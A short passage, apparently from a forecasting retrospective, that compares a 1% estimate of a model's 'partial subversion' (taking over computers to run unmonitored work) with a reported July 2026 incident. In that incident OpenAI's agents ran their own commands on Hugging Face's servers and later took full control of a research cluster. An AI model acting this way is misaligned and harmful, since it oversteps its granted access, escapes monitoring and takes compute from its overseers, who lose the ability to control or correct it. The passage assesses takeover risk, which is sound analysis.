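The forecast seems to have underestimated the risk from the developer's own agents. Dean gave OpenBrain's best model a 1% chance of "partial subversion" in December 2026. This meant that the model could take over enough computers to run unmonitored work, and that people either didn't notice or couldn't regain control without a complete shutdown. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for days, and later took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Whether this meets Dean's definition depends on how hard it was for OpenAI to regain control,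 but it came much closer than a 1% chance would suggest. The estimate may have been too low partly because Dean based it on a poll about a data centre at level 4, a standard that OpenAI had probably not reached.
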